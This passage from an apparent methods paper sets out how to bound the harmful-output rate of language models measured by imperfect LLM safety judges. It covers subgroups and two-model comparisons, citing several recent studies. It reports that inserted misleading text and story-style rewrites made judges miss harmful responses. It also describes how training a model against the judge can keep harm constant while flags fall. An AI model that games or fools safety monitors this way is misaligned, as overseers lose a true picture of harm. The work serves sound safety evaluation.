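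All these methods depend on error rates measured on one set of outputs and applied to another. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that those rates can change enormously from one set to another.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. They then had another model rewrite the responses in different styles and asked people to label them again. The new labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones, but the judges' verdicts often changed:

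| Judge | α, original | β, original | β, rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |

WildGuard's 2% miss rate comes from one miss in 50, which is compatible with a β of up to 9% at 95% confidence. Even 9% is too low a limit for the stories if the observed 12% is close to the true rate. When Eiras and colleagues added text meant to mislead the judge, WildGuard missed every harmful response. No sample of ordinary outputs could have set a limit for that case.

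The size of such effects depends on the judge. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, which raised its false negative rate from 3% to about 22%. The same sentences changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, and none of the sentences changed the verdicts of one guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, more than they vary on identical input. Stricter grading instructions cut GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate from 19.9% to 1.7%, so a team that edits its judge's instructions needs to measure the error rates again.

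The largest recent test is in Chinese. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven judges on about 35,000 responses to harmful requests that had been disguised in various ways. Other AI models supplied the reference labels, and three experts checked samples of them. By those labels, 20.1% of the responses were unsafe. The last column applies our formula to each judge's own error rates:

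| Judge | α | β | Bounds on the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 12.4% | 36.5% | 11.7% to 35.7% |
| MD-Judge | 7.7% | 53.2% | 8.5% to 33.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 6.8% | 54.6% | 8.3% to 32.1% |
| PolyGuard | 68.9% | 56.5% | 0 to 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.1% | 56.9% | 7.6% to 35.2% |
| NeMo Guard | 5.7% | 74.3% | 4.3% to 37.7% |
| WildGuard | 3.1% | 76.9% | 4.1% to 30.9% |

WildGuard misses the most harm but gives the lowest ceiling. The ceiling exceeds the true share by an amount proportional to α/(1 − β), so a judge with few false flags can give a low ceiling even if it misses a lot of harm, as long as we know its miss rate. Qwen3Guard can also label a response as disputed. The table counts those verdicts as passes, and counting them as flags would change Qwen3Guard's α to 14.9% and its β to 39.8%.

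The false positive rates in this test are probably higher than those in ordinary traffic, because every benign response answered a risky request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has a similar bias, since one judge had already misclassified its benign outputs. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, its four judges did little better than chance, so their α and β summed to nearly 1. A team that wants a floor for ordinary traffic should measure α on that traffic. With a flag rate of 2%, even WildGuard's α of 3.1% would leave the floor at zero.

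A judge's error rates also depend on the task and the subject. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B had false-positive and false-negative rates of just over 9%, but these were for judging users' prompts, not models' responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. An error limit measured on violent content therefore can't support a claim about financial advice.

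Some studies report only how well the judge agrees with people, which isn't enough to set a limit. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge reached a kappa of 0.86 with human labels on whether responses gave harmful help. If 10% of responses were harmful, that kappa would be consistent with any false negative rate from 0 to about 23%, depending on how many of the disagreements were false positives.

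For a developer who needs a ceiling, these differences matter more than sampling error. In the running example, the labelled sample gave β̄ = 21.6% and a ceiling of 2.68%. If the harmful outputs in the traffic were as hard to spot as those in the Chinese test, YuFeng-XGuard's false negative rate would raise the ceiling to 3.3%, and WildGuard's to 9.1%.

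## Bounds for subgroups and for the difference between two models

A limit on the judge's error rate across all outputs allows a much higher error rate within a small group. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the running example give medical advice, and the judge flags 100 of those 5,000. If its overall error rate is at most 1%, it can make up to 1,000 errors, and all of them could be on medical advice. Its error rate on medical advice would then be 20%, and the harm rate for that group could be anywhere from 0 to 22%.

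Separate limits have the same weakness. With 2,000 flags and an overall false negative rate of at most 20%, the judge can miss at most 500 harmful outputs. If all 500 are medical advice and the 100 flags on medical advice are correct, 12% of the medical advice is harmful and the judge misses 83% of those harmful outputs. If the 20% limit held within the group, at most 2.5% of the medical advice would be harmful.

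Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a blind spot of this kind. They gave judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% for added or altered facts but only 50–63% for omissions, where 50% is chance. A false negative rate measured mostly on added facts would be a poor estimate of the rate for omissions.

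### Averaging over groups

If the limit holds within every group, we can bound each group's harm rate separately and average the bounds, weighting each group by its share of outputs. Take two groups of 50,000 outputs, with λ = 1% in each:

| | Flag rate | Bounds on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 0 to 1% |
| Group B | 4% | 3% to 5% |
| Average of the two groups | | 1.5% to 3% |
| All outputs pooled | 2% | 1% to 3% |

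The pooled floor of 1% requires 1,000 false flags. But all 2,000 flags are in group B, where the limit allows only 500 errors. Group A could also have 500 errors, but none of them can be false flags because the judge flagged nothing there. At least 1,500 flags must therefore be correct.

Averaging the groups' floors gives a higher floor than pooling only because a group's floor can't go below zero. If the flag rates were 1.5% and 2.5%, the groups' floors would be 0.5% and 1.5%, which average to the pooled 1%. When λ is the same for every group, averaging raises the floor only if some groups have flag rates below λ and others above it. The averaged bounds are sharp, because the errors in one group don't restrict those in another.

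Limiting the error rate within every group is a stronger assumption than limiting it overall. For example, we could group outputs by the judge's verdict, with flags in one group and passes in the other. A 1% error limit in each group would then mean φ ≤ 1% and ω ≤ 1%, which gives an interval of 1.98% to 2.98%. This is much narrower, but the assumption requires at least 99% of flags to be correct, which overall accuracy doesn't establish.

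Nicoletti and colleagues also assume limits that hold within every group of survey respondents, then average the resulting bounds. This assumption is stronger, so they choose higher values of λ for it.

The limits on the judge's error rates can differ between groups. Suppose 90% of outputs are in English, where the judge flags 1.8% and we can defend ᾱ = 0.5% and β̄ = 10%. In other languages, it flags 3.8% and we can defend only ᾱ = 3% and β̄ = 50%. Averaging the groups' bounds, weighted by their share of outputs, gives an overall harm rate of 1.26% to 2.56%. Applying the looser limits to all outputs would give 0 to 4%.

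*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* similarly sets a separate range for the judge's error rates at each level of the judge's confidence. This is difficult because every group needs its own labels. In the earlier labelled sample, 30 misses among 200 harmful outputs gave β̄ = 21.6%. A group with 3 misses among 20 has the same observed rate, but its limit at the same level of risk is 41%.

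Knowing how the groups' harm rates compare can also narrow the bounds. Suppose the judge flags 3% of outputs on a version for schools and 2% on the ordinary version, again with λ = 1%. The harm rates are then 2% to 4% and 1% to 3%. If we are sure that the school version is no more harmful than the ordinary one, its ceiling falls to 3% and the ordinary version's floor rises to 2%, so both intervals become 2% to 3%.

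*Measuring Economic Mobility in India Using Noisy Data* (Li, Millimet and Roychowdhury, 2019) uses orderings like this to compare religious groups, castes, and rural and urban households. Without such restrictions, even modest measurement error leaves the paper's bounds wide. Under the paper's strongest assumptions, and with up to 20% of the sample misclassified, at least 28% of households that were poor in 2005 were also poor in 2012.

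### The difference between two models

Suppose the same judge reads 100,000 outputs from each of two models. It flags 3% of model 1's outputs and 2% of model 2's, and we can justify upper limits of ᾱ = 1% and β̄ = 20% on its error rates for both models.

| | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.02% | 3.75% |
| Model 2 | 1.01% | 2.50% |

The difference θ₁ − θ₂ is smallest when θ₁ is at its lower bound and θ₂ is at its upper bound, which gives 2.02 − 2.50 = −0.48 percentage points. It is largest in the opposite case, at 3.75 − 1.01 = 2.74 points. This range includes zero, so we can't tell from these bounds which model produces harmful outputs more often.

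These bounds are sharp if the judge's error rates can differ between the models. At the lower end, the judge makes only false positives on model 1 and only misses on model 2. To rule out that model 1 is the less harmful one, its flag rate would have to be above 3.48%, where the two intervals stop overlapping. (Nicoletti and colleagues rank countries by poverty in this way.)

### If the judge errs equally on both models

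Now suppose α and β are unknown but the same for both models. Their flag rates are

p₁ = α + (1 − α − β)θ₁ and p₂ = α + (1 − α − β)θ₂.

Subtracting one from the other removes the first α:

p₁ − p₂ = (1 − α − β)(θ₁ − θ₂).

*Balanced Accuracy* derives this formula for comparing how often models violate a policy. The factor 1 − α − β, known as Youden's J, is between 0 and 1 for any judge better than chance. The model with the higher flag rate is therefore more harmful, and the true difference is at least as large as the difference in flag rates.

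In the example, the difference ranges from 1.00 point, when the judge makes no errors, to 1/(1 − 0.01 − 0.20) = 1.27 points, when both error rates are at their limits. This interval is less than a tenth as wide as the one from separate worst cases.

There is one further condition. As in the earlier comparison of school, ordinary and red-team traffic, a shared α can't exceed the smaller flag rate. Write m for the smaller of ᾱ and p₂. If p₁ is the larger flag rate, then

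p₁ − p₂ ≤ θ₁ − θ₂ ≤ (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − m − β̄).

If we could justify no bound tighter than ᾱ = 5%, the upper end would be 1.28 points. This uses m = 2% in the formula, because a judge with α = 5% would flag at least 5% of each model's outputs, and this judge flagged only 3% and 2%. Using 5% would give 1.33 points, which is higher than necessary.

Likewise, β̄ must be lowered to 1 − p₁ if it is higher. Within these limits, every pair of α and β gives possible harm rates for both models, and the difference changes smoothly with α and β, so the bounds are sharp.

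The ratio of the harm rates is (p₁ − α)/(p₂ − α), which doesn't depend on β. Model 1 is flagged 1.5 times as often as model 2, but its harm rate could be up to twice as high, because false positives add about the same amount to both flag rates and bring their ratio closer to 1.

Shared error rates also reduce the effect of sampling error. The earlier labelled sample gave the limits ᾱ = 1.40% and β̄ = 21.6%. If those limits apply to both models, and we also allow for sampling error in the two flag rates, the difference is between 0.84 and 1.50 points at 95% confidence. The small number of false flags in that sample caused most of the uncertainty about a single harm rate, but it has little effect on the bounds for the difference.

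### How far the error rates can differ

If both models have the same harm rate θ and the same β, any difference in their flag rates comes from false positives:

p₁ − p₂ = (α₁ − α₂)(1 − θ).

When harm is rare, a difference in α can therefore explain a difference in flag rates of about the same size. In the example, a difference in α of just over one percentage point is enough. If β is 20% for both models and α is 1.1% for model 1 and zero for model 2, the harm rates are 2.4% and 2.5%, so model 1 is less harmful even though it has more flags.

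With ᾱ = 1%, a difference in α alone can't quite reverse the order, but it can when combined with a small difference in β. For example, if α is 1% for model 1 and zero for model 2, the order reverses when β is 18% for model 1 and 20% for model 2. A difference in β alone can't reverse the order, because β for model 2 would have to be above 33%, and the limit is 20%.

We can choose an assumption between equal error rates and unrelated ones by limiting how far α may differ between the models. The first four rows of this table keep β the same for both:

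| Largest difference in α (percentage points) | Bounds on θ₁ − θ₂ (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 to 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 to 1.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 to 2.48 |
| 1.0, and β may differ too | −0.48 to 2.74 |

### Why the judge might treat models differently

The judge's error rates may differ between the two models even if the judge, its instructions and the users' prompts are the same, because the judge reads the models' outputs, which differ. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reusing error rates across models is safe if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is truly correct (or, in our case, harmful), and not on which model wrote it.

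This condition can fail even if the judge has no bias towards either model. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of harmless violent stories and no other benign outputs. If such stories make up 15% of model 1's benign outputs and 4% of model 2's, α is 1.5% for model 1 and 0.4% for model 2. With β = 20% for both, the harm rates are 1.9% and 2.0%, so model 1 has more flags but is slightly less harmful.

Comparing the models separately on stories and on everything else would solve this problem, because α would be the same for both models within each group. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), for example, judges seemed to favour models from their own family, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault.

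The style of an output can also affect the judge's error rates. Some judges missed more harm when Eiras and colleagues tested them on outputs rewritten as stories, so a new model that presents harmful material in a style the judge handles badly would look safer than it is.

Training a model against the judge is even riskier. Suppose 2.5% of the old model's outputs are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of them with no false positives, so it flags 2% of outputs. Training then rewards the model for avoiding flags, and half of the harmful outputs the judge used to catch are replaced by harmful outputs it misses. The flag rate falls to 1%, but the harm rate is still 2.5%, because the judge's miss rate β has risen from 20% to 60%. Someone who assumed the judge's error rates were the same for both models would conclude that harm had fallen by at least one percentage point.

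Comparing the same model in two periods avoids some of these problems, but the traffic or the judge may change. If the developer has replaced the judge, it can run the new one on stored outputs from the earlier period.

### Evidence from recent studies

Fiedler tested the assumption on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answers removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The error rates were far from equal in biology, where one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

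| Biology, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Mistral Large's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 |

The correction made the result worse, because dividing by a small J magnifies any difference in error rates. Its 95% confidence interval, −49.3 to −19.4, also excluded the true value. Our separate worst-case bounds, with each model's measured error rates as its limits, would run from about −70 to +38 points, which includes the true difference but is too wide to be useful.

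The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, is related to Gemma 3 but also accepted only 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology responses, compared with 97.5% of Qwen's. Familiar explanations such as favouritism don't account for this result.

In mathematics, the confidence interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero for both judges. Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but using Qwen's error rates for both models put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other. Failing to detect a difference in error rates is therefore not good evidence that they are equal, especially when the models are close in accuracy.

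*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one reason a judge's error rates can differ between models. When a judge and a model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. This inflates the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company or model family. The paper recommends measuring error rates for each pair of model and judge.

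There is similar evidence for judges of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two judges on about 5.3 million outputs and found biases of up to 24% across models. The comparison can't show which judge was wrong, but at least one judge's error rates must have differed between models.

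That study also cites a finding that judges make more false positives on models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The study recommends that people check about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. That is enough to catch large failures but too few for our comparison. Even if the judge flagged none of 100 benign outputs, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and a one-point difference is enough to overturn the result.

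A judge's error rates can change with the prompts even when the models stay the same. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then pressured them with different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer checked the answers for unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts.

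The scorer found a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher with a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than with a neutral one. A second language model rated the same responses and found a difference of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both raters. Each prompt's false positive rate came from only 20 to 38 negative examples, and a test across all six prompts didn't rule out equal rates.

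Crayton also corrected one of the comparisons using error rates measured separately for each prompt, with 48 labelled responses per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the same 300 pairs of responses directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. When harm is common enough, labelling matched outputs from both models can therefore show which model produces harmful outputs more often, even if the judge's verdicts can't.
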